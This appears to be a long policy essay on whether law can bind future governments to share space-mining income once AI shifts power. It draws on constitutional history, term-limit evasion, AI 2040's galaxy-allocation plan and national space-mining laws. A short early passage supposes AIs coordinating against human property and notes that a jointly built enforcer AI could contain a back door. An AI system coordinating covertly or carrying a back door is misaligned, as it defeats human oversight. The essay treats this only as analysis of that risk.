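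Conquerors have sometimes shown similar restraint. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule until 1948, although the British also found cooperative princes useful for governing. The United States, by contrast, stripped the Cherokees of their land despite its treaties with them. Assadi thinks this was a mistake even for the United States, since other tribes had less reason to trust American offers and the wars with them grew worse. But the prospect of that harm did not save the Cherokees. In Tasmania, colonists killed much of the native population and sent the survivors to a penal colony. Assadi concludes that the weak are in most danger when a much stronger and clearly separate society arrives suddenly.

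On this account, human property is therefore safest if AIs gain power gradually and come to depend on the same property system. In January 2026 Assadi put the chance of an explosive acceleration driven by AI improving its own software at 5–10%. The argument is weaker for anyone who expects a faster transition. Assadi also doubts that AIs could coordinate as perfectly as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. AIs might not be able to verify one another's intentions by inspecting their neural networks, which are hard to interpret, and an AI they built jointly to enforce a deal could contain a back door.

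These examples count against the claim that property always follows military strength, but they are weaker evidence about a government that has its own AI workforce. When the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops after 1918, the economy suffered so badly that Lenin retreated within a few years. Part of the damage in such cases comes from people who stop working and investing because they fear losing the proceeds, whereas robots that a government owns would keep working.

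Seizing a company's mines would alarm every other owner, but abolishing a 10% levy would leave private property untouched and make mining shareholders richer, so investors might welcome it. Assadi's argument therefore protects the 90% that the company keeps better than the 10% that the public receives, unless people hold their shares of the fund as property that the government would have to confiscate.

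## The view that the future should not be bound

Some writers worry more that entrenchment will succeed than that it will fail. If the example clause worked perfectly, every company would still be paying its 10% in 2100. These writers would ask why people in 2100 should have to keep a rate that legislators chose before anyone had mined an asteroid.

### Jefferson's 19 years

Jefferson put this objection to Madison in a letter in September 1789. In a passage that Forethought quotes, he wrote that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" and that every constitution and law therefore expires after 19 years. Enforcing one any longer was "an act of force and not of right".

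Jefferson began his reasoning with debt. He argued that if people could pledge their land for debts that outlived them, they could use up its income for generations to come, and the land would in effect belong to the dead. He concluded that a generation should borrow only what it can repay in its own time. To find out how long that was, he took a table of deaths by the French naturalist Buffon and left out everyone under 21. Half of the remaining people would die within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. After that, most living adults would have had no say in the original decision.

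The figure depends on how long people live. If everyone lived to exactly 80 and the same number were born each year, adults' ages would be spread evenly between 21 and 80. Half would die within 29.5 years, so the same method would give a limit of about 30 years.

Jefferson also anticipated the reply that people can always repeal a law they dislike. He answered that factions, bribery and unequal representation hinder repeal, so a law can outlive its support. This argument is stronger against a constitutional clause that takes two thirds of parliament to change than against an ordinary statute.

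If the principle is right, though, it applies to mining rights as well as to levies. A company's permanent ownership of an asteroid deposit restricts later generations at least as much as a permanent 10% levy on the proceeds does. A legislature that let the levy expire but left the company's title permanent would do more to free the company than to free later generations.

### Disagreement and weakness of will

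The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has a different objection: the story of Ulysses and the mast does not fit a democracy. The philosopher János Kis sets out Waldron's case, before answering it, in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009). The crew should obey the earlier Ulysses over the later one because the Sirens' song takes away his judgment. Two generations of voters, however, disagree in good faith, and the balance of opinion shifts over time. If voters in 2060 would rather spend the space fund on hospitals than on cash payments, they may be wrong, but they are still capable of judging the question.

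Waldron accepts that whole societies sometimes panic, but argues that panics pass and that a compulsory delay is enough to deal with them. A country could, for example, require two votes a year apart before anyone takes money out of the fund. Waldron also thinks it presumptuous of constitution-writers to assume that later majorities will prey on minorities.

Ulysses gives his crew exact instructions, so they only carry out his will. Constitutional principles are usually abstract, and judges have to decide what they mean, so a society that entrenches such principles hands part of its power to judges. The example clause largely avoids this problem because "10%" and "equally per person" leave little to interpret, although "net value" leaves plenty. But a fixed number also leaves later voters no room to apply their own view of what is fair.

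Waldron's argument is about majorities that change their minds. The people who want to settle space law early mostly fear a government or company that no longer has to care what the majority thinks. Waldron's objection would not excuse such a government for emptying the fund, because it could not claim to be exercising democratic choice. But amendment thresholds work less well against a government that can replace disobedient police with machines than against one that obeys its courts. A legislature could therefore end up binding only the successors with the best claim to revise its decision.

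### Fixed rules that make choice possible

Rousseau thought it absurd for the will to bind itself for the future. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, starts from that remark and defends such binding. In Kis's summary of the defence, a large group cannot decide anything together until it has a procedure for deciding. If people could reopen the procedure at every vote, each losing side would demand a different one. The founders of a constitution enable later generations to act at all by making the procedure hard to change.

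Waldron replies that agreeing to decide by majority vote is not precommitment. Ulysses rules out a particular act, whereas people who agree to majority voting have not ruled out anything the majority might choose. Waldron seems right about the 10% rate, since a society can make collective decisions without fixing the tax on asteroid metal in advance.

Kis tries to defend precommitment without assuming that anyone will go mad or turn selfish. Some procedures are more likely than others to produce correct decisions, which Kis calls epistemic asymmetry. People who know this can commit themselves to the better procedure to block some bad decisions that a worse one would allow. Kis's main example is representative government. Members of parliament are a tiny part of the public, they use their own judgment, and most voters may disagree with them. If disagreement and independent judgment were enough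 reason to reject constitutional courts, they would be enough reason to reject elected parliaments too. Rousseau accepted that conclusion, but Waldron, like Kis, supports representative government.

This suggests testing each part of the example clause by asking whether legislators today or legislators in 40 years are more likely to get it right. Today's legislators are probably less biased, but they know far less about what mining will cost, how much it will yield and what people will need. They are therefore well placed to settle that everyone counts equally and that withdrawals require a public vote, but not to choose the rate.

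But a constitution that leaves the rate open is harder to defend. In the ten-group game, officials resisted because they could all see that the payments had stopped. If a committee may set any rate it considers fair, a government can appoint a friendly committee and get a rate of 0.1% without obviously breaching the constitution. A fixed minimum rate would be a reasonable compromise, although later voters might have good reasons to want a lower one.

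### Who counts, and what is a fair share?

The meaning of "equally per person" may soon become unclear. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes challenges that fast AI progress could bring in quick succession, including races for space resources and the creation of digital beings that deserve moral consideration. Lawmakers might therefore have to decide who counts as a person in the same few years in which the fund starts to fill.

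In the earlier example, a levy of $4 billion gave each of 40 million people $100. Suppose the country's data centres also run 360 million digital minds. If the law counts them, each payment falls to $10, and 90% of the money goes to the digital minds or to whoever controls them. If the law leaves them out and they have a moral claim, it excludes 90% of those it should pay. An entrenched definition could make either mistake permanent.

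Copying adds a practical problem because each copy of a digital mind could claim another payment. A reader raised this in the comments on *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, the critique of AI 2040's plan for space. The critique's author suggested treating all copies of one individual as a single recipient, which would remove the financial incentive to make copies. But two copies that had lived separate lives for 50 years might deserve two payments as much as twins do.

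Another difficulty is that the example clause pays out all the income to people alive at the time, so people born after the easiest deposits run out would receive less. Saving some of the income would help them. But if the economy grows as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, later generations will be much richer, and saving would transfer money from the relatively poor to the rich.

Nobody has a good way to settle the rate either. At 10%, whoever reaches the resources first keeps 90%, which might still be enough to outgrow everyone else. A much higher rate could discourage the first mines while costs are high and returns uncertain. Fixing the rate in the constitution would limit increases as well as prevent cuts, because a company could cite it in court against a later government that wanted 50%.

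*carving up the future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares decisions of this kind to the partition of the Americas. Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493, and within 15 months Spain and Portugal had agreed on a line dividing the lands between them. They had no maps of the region, and Columbus believed until his death that he had reached Asia. The line is why Brazilians speak Portuguese. The post concludes that it is much too soon to divide the solar system, and recommends settling procedures before outcomes, along with a minimum that nearly everyone can accept, such as ruling out immortal dictators. The comparison is a good warning against dividing territory in ignorance. But the people who already lived in the Americas had no part in the deal, and they would not have benefited from a delay that only gave Spain and Portugal time to draw better maps.

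### Commitments with an end date

Given this uncertainty, MacAskill proposes making new commitments explicitly temporary. Every major new law or institution would have a sunset clause of, for example, 20 years. MacAskill considers this especially important for the rights of AI systems and the use of space resources, because people are not yet wise enough to know what good rules would look like. Mistakes are also more dangerous than they were in Jefferson's time. His generation could make a bad law hard to repeal, but MacAskill thinks advanced AI could enforce a commitment indefinitely.

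A 20-year term may be too long if AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade, because two centuries' worth of progress would then happen before anyone had to review the law. MacAskill therefore suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. But the company with the most computers could then make the law expire sooner by using them more.

Forethought's historical example is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members started in 1964 under interim agreements. They began negotiating definitive agreements in 1969, and these came into force in 1973. MacAskill writes that starting with temporary agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

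Intelsat shows that a temporary arrangement can support a large and expensive project in space, but it is a less useful guide when one side expects to pull far ahead. In 1964 the United States had most of the technology, and its partners could hope to negotiate from a stronger position once they had caught up. In the AI scenario in this debate, the leader's advantage grows, so renegotiating after 20 years would favor the leader. The weaker parties should therefore want the longest commitment they can get.

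### Dividing galaxies in stages

The most ambitious plan for sharing space resources comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario that its forecasters recommend rather than predict. In it, the United States and China jointly regulate AI and delay superintelligence until 2040. Superintelligent systems then help human governments decide what to do with space. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that the team moved the material on space into an epilogue and a supplement on space governance because they feared that discussing which type of auction to use for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

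According to *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, the supplement considers a waiting period before people may sell their claims on cosmic resources. It also suggests releasing the resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. If each later wait were ten times as long as the previous one, the last tenth would become available in ten billion years, after the Sun has burned out. The epilogue also mentions reserving 10% for people who have behaved altruistically.

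The critique, published in July 2026, objects most to the sales of galaxies. People with money on Earth could buy other people's galaxies, so the distribution of wealth when superintelligence arrived would become permanent ownership of the universe. The epilogue finds this tolerable because even the poorest would be rich by today's standards. The critique replies that people who owned more could live longer. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and could keep a mind running for about a thousand times as long. People who expected such a permanent division would also try to grab as much as possible beforehand, and might oppose safety measures that delayed their gains. The supplement itself warns against such jockeying.

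The critique proposes shares that nobody can sell, along with its own version of staged release. Governments would allocate everything within 1,000 light-years now and leave each further 1,000-light-year-thick shell to a later competition or civic process. If stars were evenly spread, the second region would contain seven times as many stars as the first, so the first round would give away very little. The main attraction is that people could correct a mistake in one round before the next.

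A national legislature cannot allocate galaxies, but it could copy staged release by granting 20-year mining licences instead of permanent titles and leaving most deposits unlicensed. But somebody has to guard the resources that nobody owns yet. Under the 10% schedule, 90% of all resources would stay unclaimed for a century, and every powerful company would have a reason to take some early. Staged release leaves later generations free to choose how to divide the resources only if it firmly binds everyone not to take them in the meantime.

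The supplement suggests putting a superintelligent AI on every probe that leaves the solar system, as a guard to stop colonists from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops this idea and acknowledges that it would lock in whatever rules the guards enforce. Rules that are too hard to update could block moral progress, but if they are too easy to update, somebody will rewrite them for their own benefit. One suggestion is to set no end date and have the guards switch themselves off once the danger has passed, when all reachable stars have been settled and the galaxies have drifted too far apart for their inhabitants to harm one another.

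### When a rule lapses at the wrong moment

The main reply to MacAskill and Jefferson is that a temporary rule may run out just when people need it. Madison made a similar point in his answer to Jefferson in February 1790, arguing that if laws expired on a schedule, most property rights would expire with them unless legislators renewed the laws in time. He expected violent struggles between those who wanted the old rights back and those who wanted new ones, and thought property would lose value as the expiry date approached.

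Expiry would come at a bad time for a space fund. Suppose a legislature passes the example clause now with a term of 20 years, and large-scale mining begins in year 18. The renewal vote would come when the mining company is rich and the levy has just become expensive. A government that stopped paying after the law lapsed would also not be breaking it, so officials and voters would have no breach to rally against. The United States once had a tax on seabed mining that expired before commercial mining began.

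An agreement can also come up for renewal when relations are bad. *Introducing Plan A* cites New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The two countries were least able to agree on new limits on their weapons when those limits would have been most useful.

Much depends on what happens if legislators do nothing. In a hypothetical parliament of 100 members, any law needs 51 votes and a constitutional amendment needs 67. The table shows what happens to the levy after 20 years under two divisions of opinion.

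| Form of the rule | 45 want to keep it, 45 to end it, 10 abstain | 45 want to keep it, 55 to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statute | Continues | Ends |
| Statute with a 20-year sunset clause | Ends | Ends |
| Constitutional clause | Continues | Continues |
| Constitutional clause that becomes an ordinary statute after 20 years | Continues | Ends |

A sunset clause lets opponents end the levy by preventing a renewal vote or tying it. The last design avoids this by letting the extra protection expire while the levy stays in force. A later majority can then change the levy, which meets most of Jefferson's objection. Intelsat's interim agreements similarly stayed in force until the definitive ones replaced them.

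A legislature could also start the 20 years on the day of the first substantial payment. By the time the clause lost its protection, it would have recipients to defend it, and those voting on its future would know how it had worked. The clause would still be at risk if, when the 20 years ended, an AI-empowered government controlled the majority or no longer needed one.

The weight each of these views deserves depends partly on facts. If entrenched clauses have survived rulers who wanted to remove them, early law looks more promising, but avoiding mistakes in it also matters more. If clauses have lasted only while rulers needed the people who defended them, the sceptics are closer to the truth. Constitutions that outlived a change of power offer the most direct evidence. National mining laws show whether legislatures keep a promise to share once the income arrives, and the history of mineral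 rights and resource funds shows what happens when rulers or prices change. It also matters whether courts protect the public's share as firmly as a company's claim, whether companies can escape by moving elsewhere, and how far AI could replace the officials and soldiers who enforce the law.

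## Do entrenched constitutional clauses hold when power changes hands?

Entrenched clauses usually survive an ordinary change of government. They are much less likely to survive a ruler who is determined to remove them and controls enough votes or judges to do it legally. Countries entrench their rules with legal protections of very different strength, and lawmakers could give the example clause any of them.

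### From ordinary laws to clauses nobody may change

When two ordinary statutes conflict, courts generally apply the later one, because both legislatures had the same authority. If the example clause were a statute ending with "no later legislature may repeal this law", those words would have no legal effect in most countries.

In *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002), the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that this rule is a mistake. They say legislatures already limit their successors in other ways, for example by borrowing money, and that an explicit ban on repeal is no worse in principle. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport replied a year later that a law should be as hard to pass as it is to repeal. Otherwise a bare majority could require later legislatures to muster a two-thirds vote. Opponents of sharing could use the same power. In a parliament of 100, 51 members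 who support the mining industry could fix the levy at zero and require a two-thirds vote to change it, so 66 later votes for a levy would not be enough.

Some legislatures bind themselves to a procedure. Israel's parliament can pass Basic Laws, which serve as a constitution, by simple majority, according to *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments*. But some of these laws contain provisions that take more votes to change. One requires 61 of the 120 members to agree before parliament departs from equal elections. In 1969 the Supreme Court blocked a law that gave election money only to parties already in parliament, because it had passed with fewer than 61 votes. Parliament then extended the money to new parties.

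In the Australian state of New South Wales, a referendum requirement survived the election of a government that opposed it. In 1929 a conservative government passed a law that required a referendum to abolish the upper house of parliament or to repeal the law itself. Labor won the 1930 election, and parliament passed bills to repeal the law and abolish the upper house without a referendum. The courts stopped both bills. When the state finally held a referendum in 1961, voters kept the upper house. But a British statute obliged the state's parliament to follow its own procedural rules, and the final appeal went to judges in London, whereas an independent country has no such outside authority above it.

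Many constitutions require a supermajority for amendments. In the United States, an amendment needs the approval of two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. The country ratified 15 amendments in the first third of the Constitution's life, seven in the second and five in the third, according to *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* A space-sharing clause would be very safe there if anyone could get it adopted. But a supermajority requirement protects a clause only while legislators can vote freely. In March 1933, more than two thirds of the German parliament voted to let Hitler's cabinet make laws on its own, with stormtroopers in the building and many opposition members under arrest or in hiding.

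In Norway, legislators cannot vote on a proposed constitutional amendment until after the next general election, according to the news site The Local. Voters can therefore learn about a proposal before they choose the people who will decide on it, and a government that wanted to take the space fund would have to win an election first.

The best-known eternity clause is Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949. It forbids amendments that affect the principles of human dignity and democracy or the division of the country into states. The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai surveyed 742 national constitutions and found eternity clauses in 17% of those adopted before 1945, 27% of those adopted from 1945 to 1988, and more than half of those adopted since.

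Germany's Basic Law allows the German people to replace the whole document, including its eternity clause, Article 79(3). Such a clause also cannot stop an army. *The Eternal Territory?* (2019) examines Ukraine, whose constitution forbids amendments that violate the country's territorial integrity. Russia still seized Crimea in 2014. The clause does prevent Ukraine's parliament from lawfully giving the territory away, which has some value if the dispute reaches a court or a negotiation.

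Somebody also has to decide whether an amendment goes too far, and in India the Supreme Court took on that role in 1973. The Indian constitution has no eternity clause, but the judges ruled by seven votes to six that parliament may not destroy its "basic structure". The government responded by passing over three judges from the majority and making a dissenter chief justice. In 1976, while Indira Gandhi was ruling under emergency powers, parliament barred the courts from reviewing amendments at all. The Supreme Court struck this down in 1980, after Gandhi had lost one election and won the next. The doctrine has lasted through many governments since, but it protects principles such as democracy and judicial review. The 1973 ruling still let parliament restrict property rights, so the judges would probably have allowed a cut in the levy on asteroid metal.

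### How long constitutions last

An entrenched clause can last no longer than the constitution that contains it. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, traced 792 constitutional systems in independent countries from 1789 to 2006 and found that they lasted 17 years on average. They estimated that half of all constitutions are gone by age 18 and that 19% reach 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the median lifespan at 19 years.

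Constitutions lasted an average of 32 years in Western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. If a country puts the example clause into a new constitution and large-scale mining begins 30 years later, the constitution will probably have been replaced before the fund receives much money, going by the worldwide figures. The risk of replacement stays fairly high until a constitution is almost 50 years old, so lawmakers would do better to amend an old constitution than to write the clause into a new one.

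Constitutions often survive a change of regime. Elkins and colleagues found that about half of the transitions to democracy came with a new constitution within three years, as did a third of the transitions to authoritarian rule. Chile's democrats kept the constitution that General Pinochet had introduced in 1980, although they amended it heavily. New constitutions also borrow from old ones. Across 92 features, the correlation between a replacement and its predecessor was 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect match. For constitutions before and after a year with amendments, it was 0.98. A popular fund could therefore reappear in the next constitution.

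Constitutions that are easier to amend tend to last longer, which is the most awkward finding for supporters of entrenchment. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average has an estimated 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that is one standard deviation harder to amend. Elkins and colleagues explain that a leader who can adapt a constitution has less need to scrap it. Bolivia's constitution of 1828 banned all amendments for ten years, and the country replaced it after three. Ginsburg and Melton also credit easy amendment for the survival of Norway's constitution, which had lasted 200 years when The Local reported on their work. Only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had lasted 100 years.

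These figures are historical rather than experimental, and calm countries may be more likely to choose flexible rules. The United States constitution is both very rigid and very old. The figures also measure how long a whole constitution lasts, not how long a single clause does. If a government abolished the space fund by amendment and left everything else alone, the constitution would still be counted as surviving.

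### Presidents who did not want to leave

Limits on how long a president may serve are a better test of a single clause. The wording is usually clear, everyone knows the date, and the person whom the clause restrains often has a strong wish to break it. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, examined 234 occasions since 2000, in 106 countries, on which a president's last permitted term ran out. They found 60 attempts to get round the limit, of which 40 succeeded. (Their abstract gives the share of presidents who tried as at least a third, but 60 out of 234 is 26%.)

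| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Have the courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Govern through a chosen successor | 6 | 2 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **60** | **40** |

Supporters of early law can cite the fact that term limits failed on only 40 of 234 occasions (17%), though two thirds of the leaders who tried to escape them succeeded. Both figures need careful interpretation, since some presidents probably left because they expected to fail, which would mean the limit worked, and others may have wanted to retire. Outside the strongest democracies, about half of the leaders who reached the end of their term tried to stay.

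The 60 leaders amended the constitution, replaced it or found judges to interpret it in their favor, and none ignored it outright. Rwanda's amendment rules required the approval of three quarters of both chambers and a referendum. President Paul Kagame secured both, with 98.9% of the vote in the referendum. Leaders evidently thought legal cover was worth having. This supports the idea that written rules affect what rulers do, although here they mostly affected the methods rulers used.

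The only court that stopped a president from overstaying was Colombia's Constitutional Court, when Álvaro Uribe sought a third term in 2010. In 30% of the successful attempts, courts helped the president. Most of the failed attempts failed because the public resisted, and in Burkina Faso and Paraguay protesters set fire to the parliament. Versteeg and colleagues suggest that an amendment is visible and so gives opponents something to organise against. This fits the coordination account of constitutions, but it is worrying for a fund, because a government can drain one slowly through the accounts, which is less visible than a president staying too long.

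### Rights with an organisation behind them

Who resists also depends on whom the clause protects. In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, Chilton and Versteeg (2016) compared six political rights in the constitutions of 186 countries with how governments behaved. They found that governments better respected the right to unionise and the right to form political parties where the constitution contained them, but found no such link for individual rights, such as free speech.

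Their explanation is that a union already exists for its own purposes. It has members, money and lawyers, and it can tell people that the government has violated a right and that others will join the protest. People can speak freely without joining an organisation, so a government that censors them may face no organised opposition. Chilton and Versteeg's *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, which summarises their later book, adds freedom of religion to the rights that work and finds no improvement from constitutional rights to education or healthcare. Chilton and Versteeg compare constitutional rights to speed bumps rather than to the ropes around Ulysses. The rights slow a government down but do not stop one that is determined to use repression.

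*Empirical Constitutional Studies*, a review of the book, finds the results credible but points out that cause and effect are hard to separate in such data. Countries with strong unions, for example, may be more likely to write union rights into their constitutions. Still, the pattern is a bad sign for the example clause, which gives every person the same small payment and nobody a reason to form an organisation. Lawmakers could create an elected recipients' association with the right to sue the government, and set aside a little of the levy to fund it.

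Under the US Constitution, no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. California and Wyoming each have two senators, although California has more than 60 times as many people. This arrangement has lasted since 1789. The small states are unusually well organised to defend it, since each has a government, a legislature and votes in Congress. The beneficiaries of a space fund would have no comparable means of defending it unless the law provided them.

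### A promise nobody trusted

In early 1861, after seven slave states had announced that they were leaving the Union, the US Congress tried to save it with a constitutional amendment. The Corwin Amendment would have barred any future amendment that let Congress abolish or interfere with slavery inside a state. The House passed it by 133 votes to 65 and the Senate by 24 to 12, both meeting the two-thirds requirement. Abraham Lincoln said in his inaugural address on 4 March that he had no objection to making it "express, and irrevocable".

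War broke out on 12 April. Only a handful of states ratified the Corwin Amendment, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. Because the Corwin Amendment never became law, its history cannot show whether an eternity clause would have held, but it does show that such an offer does little to reassure people who expect their opponents to control the government. The seceding states relied on their own army instead. The public may be in a similar position when an AI-empowered government offers it an irrevocable share of the asteroids, but it will have no army to rely on.

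Seventy-four years earlier, a more limited promise had worked. The US Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 to the clause that protected the Atlantic slave trade. The restriction held for its full 20 years, and Congress banned the import of slaves from 1 January 1808, the first day it could. In both cases, lawmakers tried to entrench a monstrous clause. The Corwin Amendment did so with a two-thirds majority and the incoming president's support, which is a caution for anyone who wants to bind the future.

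### El Salvador changes the lock first

El Salvador's constitution of 1983 protected the country against long-serving presidents about as thoroughly as words can. Olmedo (2025), in *From Term Limits to No Limits*, counts six separate provisions against consecutive re-election. Under one of them, citizens who promoted re-election lost their rights as citizens. Another declared that a breach of the rule "compels insurrection", and an eternity clause in Article 248 banned amendments to the rules on presidential alternation. President Nayib Bukele's allies got past all of this in about four years:

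- **1 May 2021:** The legislature dismissed every judge of the constitutional court and appointed new ones the same day, without following the required selection procedure.
- **3 September 2021:** The new judges ruled that a sitting president could run for a second consecutive term. Bukele did so in 2024 and won.
- **29 April 2024:** In its last session, the outgoing legislature voted to change the amendment rule. Until then, one legislature had to approve an amendment and the next had to ratify it. The new version also let a single legislature do both, if three quarters of its members agreed to ratify.
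- **29 January 2025:** The next legislature ratified this change by 57 votes to three, as the old rule required.
- **31 July 2025:** The same legislature used the new rule to abolish the limits on re-election. It took three hours and 47 minutes.

The ruling party defended the faster procedure by arguing that the world is changing rapidly (El Salvador Now, *El Salvador Congress ratifies reform for fast track changes to Constitution*, 2025). An AI-empowered government could use the same argument with more justification. The July amendments also cut Bukele's current term from five years to three, which brought the next election forward to 2027 (International IDEA, *El Salvador*, 2025). Bukele is now seeking a third term and is the favourite to win in February (Salbert, *Bukele busca 3º mandato após mudar regra que limitava reeleição*, 2026).

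Bukele's allies took over the court first, then changed the amendment rule, and finally amended the clauses that the eternity clause protected. The new amendment rule had left the eternity clause in place, but the only judges who could have enforced it owed their jobs to the legislature that broke it. The order of events is therefore more instructive than the wording of any one provision.

The self-protection that worked in New South Wales would not have saved El Salvador's amendment rule, because the change to that rule followed the two-legislature procedure. That procedure guards against a party that wins one election, and Bukele's party won two in a row. Few people were left to resist because so many approved of the president or were afraid, not because a vague text left citizens unsure whether anyone had broken the rules. Olmedo cites a survey in which 67.3% of Salvadorans had some or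 a lot of confidence in the president, and 57.9% thought that criticising him could have bad consequences for them.

### Germany loosens its debt brake

In 2009 Germany wrote a limit on government borrowing, the debt brake, into the Basic Law. It capped the federal government's structural deficit, the part that remains after adjusting for booms and recessions, at 0.35% of GDP. An emergency clause let parliament suspend the limit, as it did during the pandemic, but the rule still constrained governments. In November 2023 the Constitutional Court voided a plan to move €60 billion of unused pandemic credit into a climate fund, and quarrels over the budget brought down the government a year later.

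In Germany's election of February 2025, the far-right AfD and the socialist Left Party together won more than a third of the seats, enough to block constitutional amendments in the new parliament. But on 18 March, a week before that parliament first met, the outgoing members voted to amend the debt brake, the constitution's limit on government borrowing. The amendment exempted most defence spending above 1% of GDP and allowed a €500 billion fund for infrastructure. It needed 489 votes and got 512, and the upper house approved it three days later.

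Everyone followed the rules, and the court refused to stop the vote. The supermajority requirement forced a government to bargain, as it is supposed to. The Greens, whose votes were essential, secured €100 billion of the new fund for climate spending. However, the amendment passed because its supporters held the vote before newly elected opponents took their seats. A rule that depends on a third of the seats for protection is weakest in this period, when its defenders have won an election but cannot yet vote.

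Germany exempted defence first. A government that wanted to reduce payments from a space fund would probably start with defence too, and in a frightening year two thirds of parliament might support it.

### Constitutions that already claim part of space

Two countries have constitutional claims to the geostationary orbit, a ring about 35,800 kilometres above the equator. A satellite there circles the Earth once a day, so it appears to stand still in the sky, which makes the orbit valuable for communications. In the Bogotá Declaration of 1976, Colombia, Ecuador and several other equatorial countries claimed the segments above their territory. They argued that the orbit depends on Earth's gravity and is therefore a natural resource of the countries below.

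Article 101 of Colombia's 1991 constitution includes the country's segment of the geostationary orbit in the national territory. Article 4 of Ecuador's 2008 constitution declares that the state will exercise rights over its own segment. Neither clause has given the country control of its segment. Foreign operators still place satellites in the claimed segments without asking permission or paying rent. Colombian officials have repeated the claim at international telecommunications conferences, where the United States and other countries have formally refused to recognise it.

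Equatorial and other developing countries gained something by bargaining. In 1988 the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates satellite positions, adopted a plan that reserved at least one position for every member country in certain frequency bands. The plan came three years before Colombia's constitution and 20 years before Ecuador's, so the two clauses cannot have caused it.

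Colombia's article also defers to international law, which gives the government an easy way to accept the situation. A firmer text would still have had little effect, because Colombian police and tax inspectors cannot reach an American satellite. The example clause avoids this mistake by covering only people and companies under the state's own jurisdiction, but it therefore collects nothing from anyone else.

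### The example clause under each lock

Suppose a government holds 60 of the 100 seats in parliament and wants the space fund. Elections take place every four years, and the government prefers to act legally, as all the leaders in the study of term limits did.

| Where the 10% levy sits | What the government needs | How soon it could act |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statute | 51 votes | At once |
| Statute that only a referendum can change | 51 votes and a referendum | Within months |
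| Constitution with a two-thirds rule | 67 votes, so seven more | When it finds them |
| Constitution with a two-legislature rule | 51 votes now and 51 after an election | Up to four years |
| Eternity clause, independent court | A new constitution | Perhaps never |
| Eternity clause, court under its control | Enough votes for an ordinary amendment | As soon as it has the votes |

The two rows on eternity clauses differ only in who the judges are, so a country that adopts this strongest form of entrenchment should protect the appointment of judges at least as carefully as the fund. Delaying the second vote also gives less protection than it used to. If the space economy doubled every year, the fund's income would be 16 times as large after the four years between votes, and the government would have far more reason to win the second vote by any means available.

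A two-thirds rule or a two-legislature rule seems the most sensible choice for a country with independent courts. Either would let later voters correct a bad rate and give opponents of a raid on the fund time to organise. In a country where one party already controls both parliament and the courts, none of these forms of entrenchment would add much protection.

Lawmakers would have to entrench the main rules on deductions as well as the levy's rate. Otherwise, a simple majority could use an ordinary law to let companies deduct more costs and shrink the levy almost to nothing.

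## Do national mining laws keep their promises to share?

The space-resource laws of the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan make no promise to share. They let companies own what they extract and do not require them to pass on any of the income. The closest match to the example clause in an existing mining law is a tax on deep-sea mining that the US Congress passed in 1980, along with a fund to share the money with other countries. The tax expired after ten years, before any company had a permit to mine commercially. The government still has the power to license mining, and companies are now applying for licences under it.

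### Who may own what

The American law of 2015 is the shortest of the four. The U.S. Code's *Space Resource Commercial Exploration and Utilization* chapter lets US citizens, including American companies, possess, own, transport, use and sell any space resource they obtain through commercial recovery. It defines a space resource as an "abiotic resource in situ in outer space", meaning something non-living in its natural place, including water and minerals. An essay in The Space Review objects that land is non-living too, which leaves it unclear what a company can own. Sunlight might also qualify, though "in situ" is an odd description of light. A legislature that used this definition for a levy should therefore mention sunlight by name.

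The Luxembourg Space Agency's text of the *Law of July 20th 2017* (2017) opens with "Space resources are capable of being owned." The law does not define space resources, but it excludes satellite communications, orbital positions and radio frequencies. The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (204) of 2025 Regarding the Space Resources Regulations* (2025) lets authorised operators own, trade, store and use what they extract.

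Under the Government of Japan's *Act on the Promotion of Business Activities* (2021), a company owns space resources it has taken possession of with the intent to own them, but only if it mined them according to the business plan in its licence. This is a useful model for a sharing rule, because a legislature could likewise make ownership depend on paying a levy.

Other countries have since passed space mining laws, including Brazil in 2024 and Italy in June 2025, according to Space4Peace's *Moon mining is getting closer to reality*. Many observers think the first four laws breach the Outer Space Treaty, but DePagter argues in a law journal comment that international law will have to change to accommodate them as more countries pass their own. If DePagter is right, countries that let companies keep everything they mine are shaping the starting point for any later treaty.

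### Licences and the information they produce

The United States has granted the property right without setting up a licensing procedure. The 2015 law makes mining subject to "authorization and continuing supervision by the Federal Government", but does not name an agency to authorise it. Congress gave the President 180 days to recommend how to divide the work between agencies.

The other three countries require a licence. In Luxembourg, ministers approve each mission, and only companies headquartered there can apply. Anyone who mines without approval risks up to five years in prison and a fine of up to €1.25 million. In Japan, the prime minister decides after consulting the economy minister. The UAE's space agency issues permits under *Federal Decree by Law No. (46) of 2023*, which covers Emirati nationals, companies headquartered in the country and foreign companies active there.

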